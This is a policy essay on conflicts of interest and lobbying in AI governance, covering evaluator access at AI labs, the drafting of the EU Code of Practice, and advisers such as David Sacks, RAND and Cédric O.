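Embedded assessors could help because staff can talk to them without taking anything out of the building. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The researchers had feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to drop METR. The METR agreement is evidence against the worst version of that fear, especially since METR had hired Greenblatt by then.

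The terms are narrower than what Altman pledged. thezvi notes that these are short pilots without access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. All three dismissed researchers consider the arrangement a retreat from that pledge.

The rules on conversations matter most for whistleblowing. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps rumours out of the findings and stops the company from suppressing a topic unnoticed. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked, and it may easily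 guess who if only a few people knew the fact. Assessors could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to confirm many facts at once, including some from documents.

Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. This gives employees a clear rule about what they can share, which is what Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to provide. However, the exclusion covers the kind of design Balesni was worried about. A developer could instead let one or two assessors study architectures on its premises, without taking notes out, and publish only whether the design makes the model harder to monitor.

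Assessors are also insiders and can leak, so a developer has good reason to vet them and log their access as it would for staff.

### Investigators who do not answer to management

A company that investigates its own critics has a conflict of interest even if it behaves well. Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access, and he says OpenAI's head of safety told him he was being dismissed. OpenAI's security team ran the investigation, but the company has not said who made the final decision to dismiss him.

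OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that could review such cases. In September, before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company what role the committee had played in overseeing the Hugging Face investigation and the work with independent auditors. The researchers later addressed their letter to the committee, among others. OpenAI does not mention any review by the committee in its statement on the dismissals.

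A reviewer from outside the company would be more convincing. A retired judge, for instance, could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the policies and the IT requests, and hear both sides. She could then publish a page stating whether the employees broke a written rule and whether others who did the same kept their jobs. The page would reveal nothing about how Astra works. The review might take a few weeks, during which the company could suspend the employees' access on full pay.

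A reviewer cannot read messages that have disappeared, so a developer should also give staff an approved encrypted channel for talking to auditors and keep the channel's logs where managers cannot open them without the reviewer's consent. Honest employees could then prove what they had said, and investigators would have better reason to suspect anyone who avoided the channel.

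## The drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

An insider at a government AI office can serve a hidden interest by changing the wording of a rule. To look for this, an outsider needs to know who could edit the text, what each interested party asked for, and what changed between drafts. The public record of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is unusually full on all three, but it has important gaps.

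The EU AI Act describes in broad terms the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Code gives specific measures for meeting those duties, including the security duties covered earlier. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show its compliance by other means.

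### Who held the pen

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting but had outside experts write the text. Academics and other independent experts would chair four working groups without pay, gather comments and turn them into successive drafts, according to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). The Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Of the other two groups, one covered transparency and copyright, and the other covered the assessment of systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

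Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They came from AI developers, other businesses, campaign groups, rights holders and universities, and all could comment on the drafts in writing. The response counts below come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

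| Date | Text | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Consultation before drafting | 427 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Invited until 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | No further round |

The chairs wrote the text, but the AI Office had considerable influence over it. The Office chose the chairs, decided who was eligible to take part, and supplied the proposal from which one working group developed its list of systemic risks. Someone who wanted a risk left off that list could have first tried to influence the officials preparing the proposal, before any participant had seen a draft.

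Once the chairs had finished, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether the Code was adequate. The Commission says it can only assess the Code as a whole and cannot amend it. It gave this answer to a member of the European Parliament who had complained that the Code seems to excuse developers, in some circumstances, from keeping records of energy use that the AI Act requires. In early 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify its position, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, a loophole that reaches the final text, whether by accident or by design, stays there until somebody revises the Code.

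### Separate meetings for developers

Developers of general-purpose models could also talk to the chairs in separate workshops because the Code is mainly addressed to them, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone else.

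At the end of April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the process. They had interviewed insiders and obtained lobbying papers, some confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a much weaker Code.

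The reported list of developers invited to the workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations met the chairs in crowded online sessions, where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They sent in questions beforehand through an app, participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. The groups' sources said nobody had distributed the promised minutes.

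In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, since the workshop list covered only about one in twelve of the participating organisations. But developers could explain their objections directly to a chair, so they needed fewer allies than campaigners, whose questions had to win an online vote.

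The Commission rejected the groups' charge. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had an equal chance to contribute, using "the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of developer-only workshops.

A better argument would have been that the difference was justified. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige anyone to include civil society at all. Developers also know which measures are technically feasible, and an unworkable rule protects nobody. However, this does not explain why the minutes would go missing or why civil society had to wait until after the third draft for a workshop. Dinah van der Geest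 of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said that by then the organisers were telling participants to expect only minor changes.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, relies on several anonymous sources, and does not say how many people it interviewed. Its account of the access rules is still credible because official documents and named participants support most of it. Its claim about the minutes depends more on anonymous sources, but the Commission could easily disprove it by producing the message in which the minutes were sent out.

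A later allegation is more serious and less well supported. At the end of June, while the chairs were finishing the text in private, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz was a principal adviser at the Commission until he retired that year, so he may well have had good sources, but the article does not identify any. If the allegation is true, these companies could propose changes to text that everyone else could not read. This would count as a leak only if whoever shared the text was not authorized to do so.

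### Three provisions, draft by draft

If the companies did weaken the Code, the changes should be visible in the drafts. The table tracks three provisions across drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the second and third drafts.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "large-scale, illegal discrimination" is a systemic risk that developers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that developers must always assess, but they must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
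| Training datasets compiled by others | "copyright due diligence" | "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" | "make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of such output | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against such output, plus a ban on infringing uses in the model's terms of use |

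Civil society wanted a broader duty on discrimination from the start. In its comments on the first draft, the digital rights group CDT (2024) asked the chairs to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It thought "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the law is especially meant to protect. It objected to "illegal" because nobody yet knows exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

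Google and Microsoft, by contrast, argued in papers they gave to member states, in identical wording, that assessing this risk should be optional. The third draft made it optional, requiring developers to assess the risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that privacy risks were also on the optional list.

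The four compulsory risks in the final Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code does not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it requires developers to conduct a structured search for other systemic risks, considering fundamental rights among other areas. This requirement is stronger than "potential consideration" but weaker than what CDT had asked for.

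The copyright provisions drew the fiercest lobbying. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft complained that the proposed measures would "reverse the burden of proof" by requiring developers to show that they had complied. The European Writers' Council wanted developers to disclose every title they had trained on, because an author cannot complain if she doesn't know whether a company used her book.

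The drafters first reduced the duty to check other people's datasets to a duty to make reasonable efforts, then removed it. Both changes favored the companies. The drafters also softened the provision on infringing output in the third draft but made it firmer again in the final Code, which came out more than two months after the campaign groups' investigation. The groups' description of prohibitions turning into suggestions therefore fits the third draft better than the text that companies signed.

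The final Code also kept the requirement that independent evaluators assess the most capable models. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers that look for a qualified evaluator but fail to find one. An employee of a non-profit told the investigators that developers had resisted outside evaluation, though much less than they resisted the copyright measures.

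The US government pushed in the same general direction as the companies. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code too burdensome and urging a pause in implementing the AI Act. The press reported the letter in late April 2025, several weeks after the third draft, so it is unlikely to explain that draft's concessions. Earlier American pressure might have contributed, since Vice President JD Vance had attacked EU regulation at a summit in Paris in February. But there is no public record of the US government requesting any of the changes in the table. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned, without the pause it had sought.

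### The argument that the drafters had gone too far

The companies objected on legal as well as commercial grounds. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act. If they were right, the third draft corrected a mistake, because thirteen appointed experts had no mandate to add duties to an Act passed by elected legislators.

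This argument is respectable, as the dispute over discrimination shows. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A modest model that sorts job applications can discriminate just as an advanced one can. On a narrow reading, discrimination is therefore not specific to advanced capabilities and does not belong on the compulsory list.

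CDT replies that Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of these risks. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this does not quite settle the matter. The AI Office added to the confusion by paraphrasing the definition in its call for experts as three alternatives joined by "or", so that serious harm to fundamental rights could be enough by itself. A chair with no connection to industry could have read the Act narrowly in good faith, though a broad reading was also possible.

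The dispute over datasets is similar. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not mention datasets that someone else compiled, so the companies could call due diligence on them a new duty. Authors could answer that a policy achieves little if a developer can avoid it by getting the same books from a third party.

### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

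Google and Microsoft asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and the next draft made it optional. The chairs may instead have been persuaded by the text of the Act, a national government or any of the other 336 responses to the second draft, or they may have changed their own minds. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might have left some parts unchanged only because they had not yet got to them. Because that draft was unfinished, later changes were not necessarily concessions.

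The identical wording in the two companies' papers suggests that one copied the other or that both copied from a third text, such as a trade association's briefing. Corporate Europe Observatory reasonably infers that the companies coordinated. But the shared wording is evidence only of how they prepared their requests, not of why the chairs granted one of them.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate a company's apparent influence. Suppose a company asks for 50 changes, and the chairs make ten of them for their own reasons, without reading its letter. Someone who obtains the letter can then publish ten striking matches. To judge the company's influence, researchers would also need to consider the 40 requests that failed and how often the chairs granted comparable requests from organisations without access to the workshops. They can partly automate such comparisons with statistical measures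 of text similarity, but similar wording would still not prove that the company caused a change.

Even so, the companies' objections probably influenced the third draft. The companies had leverage because a voluntary code that no major developer signs is close to useless. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Commission would want to give developers "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission underestimated its bargaining position, since the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the Commission can impose common rules if a code fails. In the end, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

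This leverage was public, and it would have worked even if the chairs were honest. That is a good reason to doubt that the companies needed a hidden ally among the drafters, though it does not rule out that they had one.

### The consultants

Covert influence on the Code could have come through contractors as well as the chairs. The AI Office hired a consortium to support the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The Office's call for experts had described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

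If so, its staff worked on the summary of comments, one of the most vulnerable steps in drafting a rule. The first two drafts each drew more than 300 responses, so the chairs would have found it hard to check a summary against the originals.

All three organisations had ties to companies that the Code would affect. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a Partner of the Year award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

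According to an earlier press report, Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. This may have been true, since the French companies adopting Copilot could have been the clients and Microsoft a business partner. But Wavestone would still have had a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft, so asking a consultancy only about its clients can miss conflicts of interest.

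Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were due to file a complaint with the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups alleged that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, and that the Commission should have rejected contractors with such an interest.

The Commission does not seem to have answered this charge in public. Regnier's denial came more than a month earlier and concerned access to the drafting process. When the investigators published, the Commission had not responded to their questions about the consultants. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) quotes the two groups as saying that it had not answered their follow-up questions by June either. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not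 reply.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the European Parliament about three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They covered the development of AI standards, experts who use AI to assess funding bids, and gaps between the Code and the Act, such as the one on energy records. None was about the consultants. She may have declined to investigate, or closed the case without much publicity. Neither would establish whether the consultants had a conflict of interest, and there is no public evidence that anyone in the consortium slanted a summary.

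### Which conflict rules applied

The chairs and vice-chairs faced the strictest formal requirements. The AI Office required them to have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, to act in the public interest, and to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. But it said only that it "might" publish the declarations, and its call set no limits on where a chair could work afterwards. A declaration of current interests would not reveal an informal understanding about a future job.

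The EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially. The consortium's framework contract also required it to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts of interest, and the Commission asked bidders whether they had any. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has co-written a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. He considered it important whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself.

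The European Ombudsman had already criticised the Commission, in a 2020 case, for how it awarded policy work to companies with a stake in the market concerned. The Commission has since changed its guidance so that staff can ask bidders for more information and must assess whether the bidders' proposed safeguards are adequate. The Ombudsman welcomed these changes but noted that their effectiveness would depend on the officials who apply them.

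AI Office staff are subject to the general rules for EU officials, which forbid them from handling matters where a personal interest could impair their independence. They must also behave with integrity and discretion after they leave, and report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman urges EU agencies to close revolving door gaps in conflict policies*. In another case, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that former staff can never work on legal cases they handled while working there. This ban might not cover an official who helped with a code of practice and then advised one of its signatories on how to interpret it.

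All these rules rely heavily on people declaring their own interests. That works well for honest people who are unsure whether an interest matters. But someone who wants to hide an interest will leave it off the form, and an office that doesn't check the forms is unlikely to find out.

### Lobbying, unequal access or covert capture

Most of what the companies did was lobbying, and some of it was not public. The officials who received Google's and Microsoft's papers knew who had written them and what the companies stood to gain, but the public did not see the papers until the campaign groups obtained copies.

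The Commission itself announced the separate workshops, so access was clearly unequal. Whether this was unfair is a matter of judgement. Consulting the companies that must carry out a measure is sensible, but the case for doing so in private is much weaker if the other participants never received the minutes.

There is no good evidence of covert capture, which requires a hidden interest. Neither campaign group is reported to have accused a chair of having one. The consultants' ties are a legitimate concern, but Wavestone had advertised its work with Microsoft, so the relationship was hardly hidden. The charge of covert capture would be much stronger if Wavestone failed to declare the relationship to the Commission when asked.

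This is not very reassuring, because the public record probably would not have exposed a captured insider. Nobody outside the process can compare the consortium's summaries with the original comments, and more than three months passed between the last round of written feedback and the final text without another public draft. During that time, the chairs removed the duty to check datasets. They may have had an excellent reason, and a published list of late changes, with the reason for each and who proposed it, would have let outsiders judge.

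## Interested officials and advisers in national AI policy

The chairs of the EU Code had to declare that they had no outside interest that could affect their independence. National governments have often appointed people who plainly had one, such as investors in AI companies, because they thought the expertise was worth the risk. If the government knows about the interest, the appointment is not covert capture, but the person may still skew a rule in their own favour. Judging a case requires knowing what access the person had, what interest they held, whether they disclosed it, and whether anyone can trace a specific change in a text to them.

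### What US law forbids

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a business partner, an outside employer or a company with which the official is negotiating a job also count.

A particular matter can be a contract, an investigation, or a rule aimed at one industry. Lawyers call the last kind a particular matter of general applicability. An adviser who owns shares in a chipmaker could therefore help reform income tax but not help write export rules for chips.

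A waiver lifts this ban. To get one, the official must disclose the interest, and whoever appointed them must decide in writing, before the work begins, that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their service. This test leaves a lot of room for judgement. A $50 million stake may look minor for someone with $1 billion because it is only 5% of their wealth, but a rule that doubles its value still earns them $50 million. The test is easier to meet for members of federal advisory committees, because the government only has to find that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

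Many outside experts serve as special government employees, temporary staff who work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. Unlike ordinary officials, they can accept private pay for time they spend working for the government (letter from the Office of Senator Warren, 2025), but Section 208 still applies to them.

### David Sacks's investments

In December 2024, Donald Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his AI and crypto "czar". Sacks became a special government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

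*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported a White House memo on his sale of stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. But public documents show that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The *New York Times* counted at least 449. These counts don't measure how much the stakes are worth or how much each company depends on AI.

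The White House gave Sacks waivers for both AI and crypto. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver of 5 March 2025, which covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". It let him work on rules for the whole industry but did not clear him to decide, say, a contract for a company he part-owned. The public could not check the waiver's factual claims because his financial disclosure form had not been released, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

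Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress also asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached it on 25 July 2025. Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he did the job. The lawmakers did not establish that he exceeded the limit, and could not rule it out without a list of his working days.

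### The charge against Sacks and his reply

During Sacks's time as czar, the government loosened restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. Sacks had pushed for this several times before Trump agreed. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for it.

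The *New York Times* concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denies (Fortune, 2025). Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on him to resign. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that he had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry.

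Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. A White House spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that he had addressed potential conflicts and that his insights were an asset to the president's agenda.

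The sales are good evidence against the claim that he took the job for the money, but they don't show whether he stood to gain from particular policies through the assets he kept. His appeal to the ethics office is also weaker than it sounds, because an official needs a waiver only if he has an interest that would otherwise disqualify him.

The argument for overriding state laws makes Sacks's interest clearer. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that a patchwork of 50 state regimes is "a startup killer". If so, overriding those laws should help Sacks, who has stakes in hundreds of start-ups. He would have this interest even if he sincerely believed the policy was best for the country, as his long record of opposing AI regulation suggests he did. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who lobbied against these policies, said he objected mainly to Sacks's judgement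 rather than his conflicts of interest.

### From 90 days to 30

On 26 March 2026, Sacks said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), where he could make recommendations on technology more broadly. Trump had appointed the council's first members the day before, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026).

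Sacks kept his access to drafts. That May, officials prepared an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* names three officials who briefed Sacks on the text, including the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Sacks at first indicated that he could accept it. The night before the signing, he objected that the voluntary system could become compulsory in practice, and in the morning he called Trump. The president cancelled the ceremony when some of the invited executives were already on their way.

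Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in that call. The *Washington Post* also credited calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta said those conversations took place only after the decision. Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

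Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said Sacks had secured a 30-day testing window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models. The source added that Sacks and an economic official, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for a sentence ruling out mandatory licensing.

The two texts support only part of this. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found that the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Sacks may have defended those provisions against officials who wanted a compulsory system, but he did not add them between May and June. The testing window shrank from 90 days to 30, but some companies had asked for 14, so 30 could have been a compromise that somebody else proposed.

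This is still unusually strong evidence of influence over a text, because the change is visible and an insider attributes it to a named person. The link to his investments is weaker. The order covered only the most advanced models, and Sacks had sold his stakes in xAI and Meta, two companies that build them. Start-ups that build products on such models might gain from getting them two months sooner, but the gain would be hard to estimate.

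He still had influence as of autumn 2026. Mint described him in September as a White House AI adviser, and PCAST's role is to advise the president, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majority's oversight plans include the White House's ties with industry.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

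Under President Biden, critics worried about philanthropic money. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, the research institute behind the Security Levels, had played a key part in Biden's executive order on AI. That year RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until 2022.

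RAND replied that its job is to research important issues and share its findings with policymakers. Matheny told his staff that government departments had asked for the analysis because they were worried about catastrophic risks.

One provision can be partly traced through public documents. In written testimony to the Senate in 2023, Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used that law to require such reports. The match is closer than most, and RAND had access, so its advice probably mattered. But other researchers were proposing similar measures, and the order does not record who suggested them.

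Critics feared that rules based on distant dangers would entrench the leading developers. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a poor example of this, because it applied to those developers and spared companies training smaller models. It also ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Section 208 would have been of little use here because it concerns officials' financial interests, and a research institute that advises the government is not an official. It also does not cover a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, even if a donor who shares the belief pays the researcher's salary.

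### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico described a similar arrangement in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded largely by Open Philanthropy, paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent and did not push fellows towards particular policies.

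That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also financially supported a group of AI fellows placed in Congress by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies did not influence the fellows' work.

In both programmes, the office knows who pays the fellow, but someone reading a bill probably does not. No clause has been traced to a fellow. Congress passed no broad AI law in that period, so a researcher would have to look at failed bills and hearing questions, where a fellow's influence is even harder to find. Section 208 does not apply to Congress.

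### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The following spring, three researchers founded the AI company Mistral, and O became an adviser and shareholder. The French magazine *Capital* reported that shares he had bought for about €176 were worth some €23 million by December 2023.

When O left office, France's transparency authority set conditions on his new consultancy, including three-year limits on lobbying his former colleagues. It also objected to his joining the board of Atos, a French technology company. Mistral did not exist while he was a minister, so he could not have favoured it in return for a job. The danger was that he would use his contacts on its behalf.

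In June 2023, he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the draft AI Act. That September, the French government put him on a committee advising it on generative AI, together with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. In November, France, Germany and Italy made a proposal close to what Mistral wanted. It would have replaced binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which others build products, with self-regulation through codes of conduct.

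O has denied breaking the authority's conditions. His position at Mistral was public, although fewer people knew the value of his shares. There is no good evidence that he caused the three countries' proposal. Mensch was also arguing openly against regulating foundation models, and the French government had its own reasons to protect a national champion. The final Act kept binding duties but made them lighter for many open-source models, which suited Mistral but which other companies and open-source developers had also requested.

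### Matt Clifford and the UK's action plan

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in start-ups, many of them in AI. He helped prepare the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 under a Conservative government. Labour then commissioned him to write its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, and made him the prime minister's adviser on AI. He left that role in summer 2025.

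The plan recommended making the UK's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. These rules determine when a developer may train on copyrighted work without permission. Writers and musicians objected, and critics pointed to Clifford's investments. The government said that he had declared his interests and that it managed them under its usual rules. He also chaired ARIA, a public research funder that publishes its board members' interests.

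Clifford's influence is easy to see because he was the plan's named author and the government published a response to each of his 50 recommendations. Readers could discount his advice if they thought his investments had affected it. Even so, the government had opened a consultation on a copyright exception the month before the plan came out, so he may have been endorsing a policy that officials already favoured.

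### Staff of the national AI institutes

The UK and US institutes that test advanced models have hired heavily from developers. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK institute. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the UK institute and later succeeded Clifford as the prime minister's adviser.

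Officials also leave government for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, calls such hiring another tool the industry uses to seek lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but there is no evidence that Kelly changed a test or a guideline to please a future employer. Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating for a job, so it does not cover officials who privately hope for one.

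Ian Hogarth, an investor who became chair of the UK institute's predecessor in 2023, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools. Divestment is a cleaner solution than a waiver, at least for interests that can be sold.

Secondments to government are growing, though most are for building software rather than writing rules. Meta gave $1 million for a fellowship that was to place AI engineers in the UK government from January 2026. The US government's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, lets managers from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI take leave to work in federal agencies. Someone who expects to return to a developer has a stronger interest in its success than someone who has left for good.

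### Two cases from late 2026

Michael LoSapio, a cybersecurity officer at the software company Palantir, is Trump's nominee to lead CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. Under the June order, CISA helps set the threshold for which AI models the government examines. Senators questioned him in November, and his was one of several nominations in difficulty, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His employer is public knowledge, and he has not yet had a chance to change anything at CISA.

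Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a member of PCAST and was a top adviser to Trump on AI policy. His commercial interest was obvious to everyone.

Huang has not admitted to helping China, and no court has tested the officials' conclusion about the woman. Nobody has publicly linked the relationship to the wording of a policy. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that House investigators scheduled an interview with him for the start of December. The investigators should ask what he told the White House, because an ethics form that lists shares and employers can miss a relationship that a foreign service could exploit.

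| Case | Access | Interest | Disclosed? | Specific change traced to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House adviser, then PCAST co-chair; briefed on the May 2026 draft | More than 400 technology investments, held with his firm | Partly, through waivers and memos | Testing window cut from 90 days to 30, according to one unnamed source |
| RAND | Advised on Biden's AI order | Funding from Open Philanthropy | Grants public, but not mentioned in the order | Reporting duty closely matches public testimony |
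| Congressional fellows | Worked in lawmakers' offices | Salaries paid by philanthropists or companies | To the offices; less visible to readers of bills | None known |
| Cédric O | Government AI committee and former colleagues | Mistral shares | Role public; value of shares less so | None established |
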